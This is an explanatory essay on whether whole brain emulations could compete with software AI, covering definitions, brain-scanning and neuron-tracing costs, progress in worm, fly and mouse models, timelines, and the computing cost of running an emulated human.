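# Could a Brain Emulation Compete with Software AI, and Who Would Count as Human?

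## What a brain emulation is and what it would compete with

A brain emulation is a computer program that copies the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. It is also called a whole brain emulation, an upload or an "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), an article from the Allen Institute in Seattle, puts the first such emulation a few decades away. The idea circulated in fiction and philosophy long before it had a technical plan. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) provided one, following a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Its roadmap covers the instruments, models and computers that emulation would need, and it lists the assumptions that could make the plan fail if they turned out to be false.

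A brain emulation would compete with software AI, which engineers design and train without copying anyone's brain. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and now write, program and carry out long tasks. An emulation of a good lawyer should be able to do the lawyer's work, and whoever ran it could make copies. But software AI already does some of that work, so the emulation's value depends on what it would add.

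### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres, and when they add up to enough, it sends a spike down an output fibre. That fibre meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong written with an AI model's help, gives the number of synapses as 170 trillion. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Much of what a person has learned seems to lie in the pattern of these strengths.

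A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them, and it cannot be run by itself. A working model also needs the strength of each synapse, how each type of cell responds to its inputs from one millisecond to the next, and the update rules by which cells and synapses change over hours and weeks. Without update rules, a program could react but not learn. The essay's author expects such a "frozen" copy to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

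### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator reproduces another machine's low-level functions to run that machine's programs. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap formally distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives inputs I, moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states,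 so the matching outputs cannot come from a clever choice of G. Taken strictly, this definition would rule out emulating any brain, because brains are very probably chaotic and the smallest initial error would grow until the copy and the original diverged. The roadmap therefore also gives a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already in the brain. The emulation would then do something the person might well have done.

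Many brain models fail this test even though their parts resemble neurons. The roadmap's list of large simulations includes one from 2005 with 100 billion neurons, slightly more than a person has. A program connected them at random, so the model had nobody's memories. Simulating one second of brain activity took 27 processors about seven weeks.

A language model trained on someone's diary would not be an emulation, because it resembles the person but has nothing like the person's brain inside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and explains that a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, however, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the real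 event or report that it had no such memory. Sandberg and Bostrom had made a similar point about recording everything a person sees and does. A lifetime of such recordings would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and a copy needs the strength of each one and the two cells it joins. This is a good argument that a diary cannot yield an emulation, but it doesn't settle how useful a behavioural imitation might be, meaning an AI that learns to act like someone from their words and choices alone.

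Brain-inspired AI, or neuromorphic AI, borrows principles from the brain without copying an individual brain. It isn't sharply distinct from ordinary software AI, since artificial neural networks began as mathematical models of biological ones. As a competitor to brain emulations, it belongs with software AI. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from a careers-advice organisation, warns that the data gathered for emulation could teach researchers enough neuroscience to build neuromorphic AI instead.

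The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a "minimal brain emulation" as one that covers approximately all the neurons, follows an accurate connectome, distinguishes cell types, treats each neuron as at least a single point with its own dynamics, and runs at the timescale of spikes. The website defines "whole brain" as 95% of neurons, while the full survey uses 90%. The startup Eon Systems has claimed a full emulation of a fruit fly's brain, connected to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts its size at just over 125,000 neurons. A fly has about 140,000, so that is about 89%, slightly below both thresholds. When the article appeared, Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part of the work.

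The minimal list leaves out learning, which matters more than a few percentage points. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate question of degree. A program could therefore count as a minimal emulation and still be useless as an employee. Anyone who wants to hire the person needs a faithful emulation, one that keeps the person's memories, character and way of learning over months and years.

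### Copying without understanding

The case for emulation is that it doesn't require anyone to explain how a brain produces a legal argument, which nobody can do. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an essay by an economist, compares the task to porting software, which means moving it from one kind of machine to another. A programmer can port an accounting package without knowing any accounting, provided she knows what each instruction means on the old machine and can reproduce it on the new one. Building software AI is closer to writing the package from scratch.

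In a brain, small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) play the role that instructions play in a computer. Hanson supposed that researchers would one day have a "good enough" model of how each kind of unit changes state when its neighbours act on it. They would then take a brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and simulate them all on a computer. The result should respond to inputs much as the original did, though not in every detail. He thought a good enough model of the units ought to exist, because physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brain states survive small disturbances, but he acknowledged that it might be hard to find.

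According to the roadmap, brain emulation assumes that brain activity is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour. The usual support for this assumption is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that a physical system can. Even if the thesis is true, the computation might be too slow to be useful.

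Scale separation is the riskier assumption. It means that below some level of detail, individual events stop mattering, so a model can leave them out. For example, physicists can predict a laser beam without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too. Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision, which gives some reason to worry that they do. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants put the necessary level of detail between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two thought that emulation might have to go down to protein complexes, at least at first.

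Sandberg and Bostrom held that an emulation could do a human job without any strong metaphysical assumption being true. Hanson similarly noted that an emulation would have to act as though it had feelings, whether or not it had them. Only the further claim that an emulation has experiences like the original's depends on multiple realizability, the view that different physical systems can have the same mental state. An employer could therefore find out whether an emulation is good at its work without knowing whether it experiences anything.

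The porting analogy is weakest when it comes to documentation. A programmer can look up what the old machine's instructions do. Researchers understand fairly well how neurons behave over milliseconds, but poorly how they behave over days, the timescale on which learning happens. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives one reason: the imaging methods sharp enough to show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot watch the same synapses change over a week. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded from the start that emulation needs some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect.

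The survey's list of requirements reflects the same difficulty. In 2008 the three main capabilities were scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. Zanichelli and colleagues ask for these:

- recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, which shows how the cells behave and gives the finished model something to match
- mapping the wiring after death, which shows what connects to what
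- modelling the two together on a computer, with a body and surroundings for the model to act in

Recording neural activity now comes first because researchers still cannot reliably infer what a circuit does from how it looks. No one has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, so much of the activity data for a human brain would have to be inferred from rules learned on smaller animals.

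### Four meanings of "competitive"

Hanson's scenario in "If Uploads Come First" assumes that computers match the brain's power well before programmers can write human-level intelligence. Emulations would then be the only machines able to do most human work, and they would attract heavy investment. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom could still write that AI, unlike emulation, had no clear measure of how far it was from success, though they listed it among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

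Whether a brain emulation could compete with software AI depends on which arrives first, which costs less per hour of work, which does the work better, and which one people will trust to do it. An emulation can be ahead on one of these and behind on another for the same job.

An emulation that arrives later than software AI and loses to it on cost and quality might still be chosen for some jobs. Suppose companies used to ask for a certain judge, now retired, by name when they had a dispute. By the time anyone can emulate her, software AI has been drafting rulings for ten years, at a small fraction of what her emulation would cost per case, and lawyers who don't know who wrote a ruling prefer the software's reasoning. The companies might choose her emulation anyway, because they know her record and would accept a defeat from her that they would contest from a system with no record they cared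 about. A drug company hiring a head of research has less need to rely on character, because experiments will test most of that person's decisions, so the cheaper and more capable system probably gets the job. The roadmap has a level of success for emulations that can "fill and be accepted into" a social role, which are separate achievements in a job like the judge's.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* favors software AI over emulations on all four questions. It predicts that AGI, software AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, will come first, and that emulations will be more expensive and less capable when they follow. On trust, it argues that developers can inspect and test a language model far more thoroughly than a person. 80,000 Hours sees a possible advantage for emulations, since people have long experience of understanding human minds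 and an emulation might keep human motives, though the motives might not survive so strange an environment and humans can be cruel in any case. Emulations seem to have their best chance of competing on trust. The essay also allows that some uses may specifically require a human, with a particular person's identity or values.

This is a problem for anyone trying to make an emulation more competitive on cost and skill. Its makers could use approximate update rules, but the essay compares the likely result to the effect of years on a drug, which leaves the person recognisable but alters their mood, learning and personality. They could produce an edited emulation, changed after the scan to remember or learn more, but that would be a larger intervention than any drug. Or they could train a smaller neural network to reproduce the full emulation's output at lower cost. If this distilled emulation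 learns only from outward behaviour, it no longer copies the inner causes of what the judge says. On the survey's definition it is then a simulation, like the model trained on the diary, though with much better data. The companies trusted the emulation because they took it to be the judge, so they would have to decide how much of her can be lost before it becomes software AI with her manner.

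## Building an emulation, and whether software AI arrives first

Every imaging method detailed enough to show all the synapses in a human brain destroys the tissue, so an emulation of the retired judge would have to begin with her death. A team would then preserve her brain, cut it up, image it, trace its wiring, work out how its cells behave, and run the result in a simulated body. Researchers have got as far as tracing the wiring in worms and fruit flies, but they haven't completed the whole sequence for any animal. If the remaining steps take decades, software AI will probably have taken over much of the judge's work before anyone can emulate her.

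### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The first step is chemical fixation, which holds the brain's structure in place. It must preserve details as small as synapses, which are a few hundred nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers need images with a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres to trace these structures. They can store fixed tissue for years before imaging it, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping a mammal's brain very hard but physically possible.

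The established method is to cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the work for a human brain by scaling up from a mouse brain, which it puts at 80 microscope-years (80 microscopes running for a year, or the equivalent). A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would need about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion.

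Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution, though the essay describes the scan as something that has happened. The 80 microscope-years are a projection, and other projections are higher. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that allowed for 20 microscopes running for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues think a five-year mouse scan would take 40 to 50 of the latest multi-beam machines. That is at least 200 microscope-years, which scales up to about half a million for a human. The essay's rough cost estimate holds up better. Schons, who led the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, multiplies the likely price of a first mouse connectome by 1,000 and also arrives at about $100 billion.

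Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue. Once the tissue is 16 times its original width, an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. The swollen tissue also takes up stains for particular proteins, which can distinguish receptors that look alike under an electron microscope. The best such pipeline, LICONN, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that pace, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Another instrument, ExA-SPIM, captures image data about 56 times as fast, so the LessWrong essay divides by that factor and gets 16,000 microscope-years and a cost of around $4 billion.

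The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues confirms both speeds, but nobody has combined the two systems. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres, in tissue swollen to four times its width. Swelling the tissue to sixteen times its width would improve that to about 60 nanometres, which is still three times as coarse as LICONN's 20. The estimate therefore assumes sharper optics with no loss of speed. It also leaves little money for anything except microscopes, since 16,000 of them at $250,000 each would cost $4 billion. The scan would also need one or two thousand technicians, and staining for more proteins than one pass can show would require imaging the brain again.

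Claude Opus 4.6, the AI model that helped with the main text, wrote most of the essay's appendices, and they contain mistakes. One appendix divides the brain into cubes a millimetre wide and gives their width after sixteenfold expansion as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres. It also gives the imaging time for each cube as 6.5 hours, although LICONN needed that long for a thousandth of the volume. Neither mistake affects the two headline figures, which follow from the main text by simple arithmetic, but all of the essay's estimates are rough.

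The next step is tracing the neurons through the images, which until recently was the most expensive step. Images of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill at least a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Software joins the images into a three-dimensional model and traces each neuron through it, and people correct the errors. In the largest human sample so far, a cubic millimetre of cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the first release had 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, cuts the human work about 80-fold. The remaining work would still occupy nearly two million people for a year.

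A human connectome therefore can't be mapped until there is software whose output hardly needs checking. Schons and many of the experts he consulted expect such software soon. If they are right, one of the main advances in emulation will come from software AI, its supposed competitor.

### How the cells behave, and how they change

The figure of 170 trillion synapses for the finished diagram is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 164 trillion for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The diagram doesn't show how neurons behave, so modellers describe each neuron with an equation and adjust its parameters until it reproduces the real neuron's firing. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters.

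To adjust the emulation's parameters directly, researchers would have to record every neuron in the living brain. Surgeons have recorded about 100 human neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible. Even a complete recording wouldn't be enough, because many different parameter settings can produce the same activity. To tell these settings apart, researchers switch chosen neurons on and off and see how the others respond. In animals, they genetically alter the cells and then control them with light, but they can't currently do this in people.

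Rules for predicting a cell's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules will have to come from small animals. Researchers at Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus have started with a young zebrafish, recording about 70,000 of its neurons during behavioural tasks and then imaging the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the connectome to be ready in 2026. Nobody yet knows how well rules learned from a fish would apply to humans.

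Update rules are the hardest gap to fill. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over fractions of a second, and more lastingly over minutes and hours. Over days and weeks, new synapses form and old ones disappear. The slower the process, the less researchers know about it. A copy of the judge with frozen synapses could react to a witness, but she would not remember the testimony the next day.

A scan shows each synapse only once, so it can't reveal the rules for how synapses change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* proposes finding these rules by growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, preserving them after a set time, and measuring which molecules have changed. Each measurement uses up one neuron, and the neurons need one to three months to mature first. The essay estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million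 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which is more than its estimate for the cheaper scan. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own fixed rules, but more than 100 million could be needed if the rules depend on what neighbouring cells are doing. Neurons in a dish also may not behave as they do in a brain.

Simulating the molecules on a computer would make the dishes unnecessary, but it is much slower. A published simulation of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump that receives a synapse, took about 2,400 processor-core-hours to cover ten seconds. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more pathways. The essay estimates that each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

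The author hopes researchers would have to solve the problem only once, because most differences between people seem to lie in their wiring. But he also points out that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme, COMT, measurably affects how a person thinks. If such small differences matter, the judge's emulation would need her own version of the update rules. The essay suggests deriving it from her genes by simulating her proteins, which nobody can currently do.

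### What models of worms, flies and mice have done

The table shows how far the work has come in the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Furthest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half | 136 neurons moving a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% | Circuits for eye movements and for following visual motion |
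| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, but not cell by cell | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2%) | About 1 million | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (0.00007%) | About 100 with one probe | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring |

The usual embarrassment for the field is that nobody has faithfully emulated the worm C. elegans, even though its wiring diagram appeared in 1986. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail. The simulated neurons drive a body with 96 muscles, which zigzags as a real worm does when it follows a chemical trail. The model's synapses are fixed, and the modellers used an optimisation program to find synaptic properties that reproduced recorded activity, rather than measuring them.

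One practical problem, Schons explains, is that a crawling worm swings its head and coils its body too fast for any program to track all its neurons. The wiring diagram is also an incomplete guide to behaviour. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Worms rely unusually heavily on this kind of signalling, so a human wiring diagram might be less misleading, but nobody has been able to run the same test on people.

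The strongest result comes from flies. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the connectome to model the adult fly's brain, with over 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and the sending cell's predicted chemical messenger determines whether the connection excites or inhibits.

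The team fitted only one number, a scale factor for all the synapses. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons were activated 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They activated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with recordings and experiments on real flies. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right. Nobody had trained it to feed or groom, so this is good evidence that wiring alone determines much of what happens in a simple reflex.

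A judge's work is very different from a reflex, however. The model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also can't learn, leaves out direct electrical connections between cells, and treats dopamine as a simple "on" signal. The team mostly tested two circuits that biologists already understood well. Shiu also co-authored the survey that describes these results. According to the website of Zanichelli and colleagues, he owns shares in Eon Systems, the startup that claimed to have fully emulated a fly.

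A simulated body like the one in Eon's demonstration can move convincingly without a fly's brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary artificial neural network to steer a virtual fly, and the virtual fly reproduced the walking and flight of real flies, including sharp turns. A video of a simulated fly walking is therefore weak evidence that a connectome controls its movement. Outsiders could test this by scrambling the wiring and seeing whether the fly still walked, but they would need the unreleased code that links the brain to the body.

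No one has a mouse connectome, so mouse models cover only parts of the brain. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute simulated about 52,000 detailed neurons from the visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The model matched the firing rates of real neurons, but researchers later found that its pattern of electric currents was wrong and had to adjust its connections. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings and predicted rather well how a mouse's neurons would respond to new films, without using a wiring diagram. Their model still counts as a simulation under the survey's definition.

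The human-scale models are mostly tests of computers. A team at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team used an MRI scan to set the density of neurons in blocks three millimetres wide and other scans to set the odds that two blocks were connected, but none of these scans can show individual synapses.

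### Which is likely to come first

Hanson's scenario, in which emulations come first, was partly right about computing power, since computers can already simulate as many simple neurons as a person has. But the data needed for an emulation are still missing, and software AI has advanced without them. By 2023 even Sandberg, who co-wrote the original roadmap, was asking whether emulation would be late. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists his talk as "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?"

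Schons gives the most detailed forecast. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, in three to eight years, with an investment of about $100 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, gives a slightly higher figure, in the low hundreds of millions. If the small-animal emulation works, Schons thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Either could cost ten times as much, and he allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which would move the human emulation to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

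These dates are for a generic human brain. Researchers will have to pool data from many people to get enough, so Schons expects the first emulations to have no particular person's memories or personality. Emulating a specific person, such as the judge, would take longer.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. On that forecast, AGI would arrive before emulations even if Schons's optimistic date holds. For emulations to come first, AGI would have to take much longer than forecast, or emulation would need something like the hundreds of billions of dollars that now go into AI. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A long enough moratorium on AI could also reverse the order.

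AGI would also speed up emulation, but the two forecasts disagree about how much. The essay estimates that an emulation would follow AGI by about six months if nearly everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but that more than a year is more likely. Very capable AI could trace neurons at almost no cost and design better experiments, but it couldn't make neurons mature faster or skip the weeks of chemical preparation. The steps also have to happen in order, because researchers need some update rules before they can test a mouse emulation, and a working one before they risk a human brain. Schons is more sceptical about how much AI would help. He points to dozens of interdependent steps and to laboratory skills that take years to learn, and he keeps his forecast in the 2040s despite recent progress in AI.

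A year might be enough to get some human brain model running, but it seems too short to produce a copy of the judge that the companies would accept. A faithful emulation has to keep her character for years, and the only sure way to check for drift is to run it and wait. The essay puts an emulation's top speed at about five times a person's, so testing two years of her life would take almost five months. If the copy then turned out to be subtly wrong because the scan had missed an important molecule, the team couldn't rescan the brain, because scanning had destroyed it.

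Software AI would keep improving in the meantime. According to the essay, AI is unlikely to stall at just the level needed to build emulations, and that seems right unless governments force it to stop. The judge's emulation would therefore most likely enter a market where software AI has already been doing legal work for years.

### What partial emulations could give AI developers

Emulation research might help software AI arrive sooner. Long before anyone has a complete human emulation, researchers will have working models of some parts or principles of the brain. An AI developer needs only one useful trick from these models, such as a way to learn from fewer examples, while a complete emulation has to get nearly everything right. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours raised this worry about emulation data. Schons presents the same possibility as a benefit, and recommends using brain models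 to study nature's computational solutions so that people can apply them elsewhere.

The main reply is that neuroscience has given AI rather little so far. An appendix to the LessWrong essay sorts 20 important ideas in deep learning by how much the brain influenced them. Only two were strongly influenced, the neural network itself and the convolutional network, an early success in image recognition. Another five were weakly influenced, and 13 were not influenced at all, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one well-known case, computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning, a way to learn from errors in predicted reward, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found dopamine cells behaving in a similar way.

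The appendix then estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives a speedup of 0.2% of a year, or a little under a day. The most generous figures in its table give four days.

An average speedup of a day can hide a small chance of a much larger one. The appendix also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience discovers something fundamental that AI lacks, which would bring AI forward by five years. If $100 million of research contributes 7% of one year's chance, it has about a 1 in 700 chance of causing that five-year jump. The average is still only two and a half days, but the possible harm is much larger. The original estimate also treats emulation research as ordinary neuroscience,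 although it aims directly at how brains learn, which is probably what AI developers would most like to know. And $100 million is a small part of what emulation would cost. If the original estimate grew in proportion to spending, $30 billion would bring AI forward by about eight months, though later billions would probably do less than the first.

None of this is likely to change which arrives first while AI is well ahead. It matters more if AI progress stalls for lack of a new idea, because emulations might otherwise catch up. AI developers would then have a strong reason to search the brain for the missing idea, and they could use it as soon as a partial emulation revealed it, years before anyone emulated a whole person.

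Connectomics might also help make AI safer. A map of the brain's reward circuits could show how human motives and values develop, and the essay's author agrees that such findings would arrive long before a full emulation. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't help emulations compete. If developers learned how to give software AI more human motives, emulations would lose some of their advantage in trustworthiness.

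Machine learning will have to fill some of the gaps in an emulation, and this could make it less like the person. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) show that this doesn't always happen. They used real wiring to build a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown parameters until the model could detect motion in film clips. Its neurons came to respond to movement much as a fly's do, although the model was trained only on the task. The result depended heavily on the correct wiring, which evidently left the training few other ways to solve the problem.

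With less data, training can more easily arrive at a solution that differs from the brain's. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex but had to infer their connections from the cells' shapes. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the simulation's activity resembled a real rat's in several respects, but that quite different connections might have produced the same match.

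For the judge, the risk depends on which gaps the software fills. Experts can check a program that traces nerve fibres by tracing some of the fibres themselves, but they couldn't check her update rules that way. If the team trained the missing rules until the emulation behaved like a sensible adult, it might learn from a long trial as most people would and reach a verdict that she would not have. Training the rules on her old judgments would restore her habits on familiar questions, but on new ones the companies would be relying partly on an imitation of her behaviour.

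## What an hour of emulated thought would cost

Even if a team scanned the judge's brain, worked out her update rules and built a working emulation, someone would still have to pay for the computers whenever she heard a case. A fairly detailed model of the brain would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, roughly 200 times what a senior professional charges.

That figure could be far too high or far too low, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). Working through one calculation is useful because it shows which assumptions matter.

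### Counting the arithmetic

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two reference models. The simpler one uses basic neurons like those in the whole-brain fly model. The detailed one divides each neuron into five connected compartments and tracks how channels in the cell membrane open and close. Its synapses weaken with heavy use and recover when less active. The LessWrong essay that compared emulations with AGI bases its cost estimates on the detailed model.

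This model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain time. At each step a neuron takes about 345 operations and a synapse about 8. For a whole brain, that gives:

- neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it.

AI chips are usually counted in units of Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor built for data centres. It peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only on circuits designed to multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, as language models do. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so an emulation would have to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which run at 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At that speed, an emulation needing 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would require about 209,000 chips.

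Zanichelli and colleagues were more optimistic. Using the H100's peak speed, they thought a human emulation would be within reach of Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI had built with 100,000 of the chips. But the chips' general-purpose circuits would supply only about half the computing power the model needs.

Even 209,000 chips wouldn't be enough to run the model this way, because they couldn't read their memory fast enough. The program has to read 170 trillion synapses, at 16 bytes each, 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so it would take 9 million chips. Arranging the data cleverly might reduce that to 900,000.

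### Why memory sets the limit

Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so no spike arrives at a given synapse in at least 99.9% of the steps. Between spikes, the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the program can ignore the synapse until a spike arrives and then calculate all the decay at once. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

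The emulation as a whole gains much less than this 800-fold saving, because a neuron's voltage changes continuously and the program must still update it at every step. Neurons' share of the arithmetic rises from 2% to more than 90%. The essay's estimate, which allows for delays in passing spikes between chips, is an overall saving of 10 to 50 times. This estimate is based on tests of networks small enough to fit on one chip. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings, but warn that the savings shrink in dense networks where many neurons fire at once.

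With this method, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but they couldn't hold the brain, because every synapse takes up memory even when it is inactive. The reference model also leaves out the long-term changes to synapses that the judge needs to remember yesterday's testimony. Recording them would double the storage to 32 bytes per synapse, according to the essay's appendix. The total would then be about 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes. The website of Zanichelli and colleagues gives 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain, but their models don't include this kind of learning.

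An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the 3 to 5 petabytes required in the essay's main text would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The main text concludes that 10,000 to 40,000 would be enough because the appendix compresses the brain data in two ways. It first stores numbers with fewer digits, which reduces the total to 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 40,000 chips. It then deletes the weakest synapses until 2 petabytes remain in its central case and 1 petabyte in its optimistic one. It rounds these to 20,000 and 10,000 chips, though they need 25,000 and 12,500. The main text says deleting synapses could lower the range further, but the range already depends on it.

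Reaching 2 petabytes would mean deleting about 40% of the judge's synapses, and nobody has tested this on a detailed brain simulation. Each weak synapse may matter little, but together they could hold some of what she knows. Her emulation might speak and reason normally but have lost the details of old cases. Without any deletion, the cost would be at least $80,000 an hour. The number of synapses is also uncertain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper that measures the world's computing in units of one brain, cites estimates of up to 1,000 trillion for the cortex alone, which would raise every memory figure here about sixfold. The essay's central estimate of 20,000 chips therefore looks optimistic.

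At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The essay estimates that a senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would have to become 200 times cheaper to compete. The chip price is the least doubtful part of this calculation. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would raise the emulation's cost to $47,000 an hour. Short-term rentals cost more, mostly between $2 and $7 an hour according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a survey published by a company that rents out chips. The 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists an Amazon price of $5.97, at which the emulation would cost about $119,000 an hour.

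On top of rent, the cheaper scan, at about $4 billion, would add roughly $46,000 an hour if its cost were spread over ten years of running a single copy continuously. A second copy would halve that share, and a hundred copies would reduce it to about $460 each. Hiring the $200 professional adds no comparable cost, because her training is already paid for.

### Why it could not run much faster than a person

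A faster emulation would do more work for each hour's rent. If the judge could do five hours of thinking in one hour, each hour of her thought would cost $8,000, or 40 times the professional's rate.

The essay estimates that an emulation could run at no more than about five times normal speed. At normal speed, the chips have 100 microseconds for each step, and they must all finish and exchange spikes before any can start the next. At five times normal speed, they have 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons, and updating those takes 11 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for the synapses and communication. At ten times normal speed, the whole step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, which is less than updating the neurons alone takes.

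Using more chips would leave each chip with fewer neurons to update, but it would also raise the hourly cost. Adding chips stops speeding up the emulation well before it reaches 100 times real time, because at that speed each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back.

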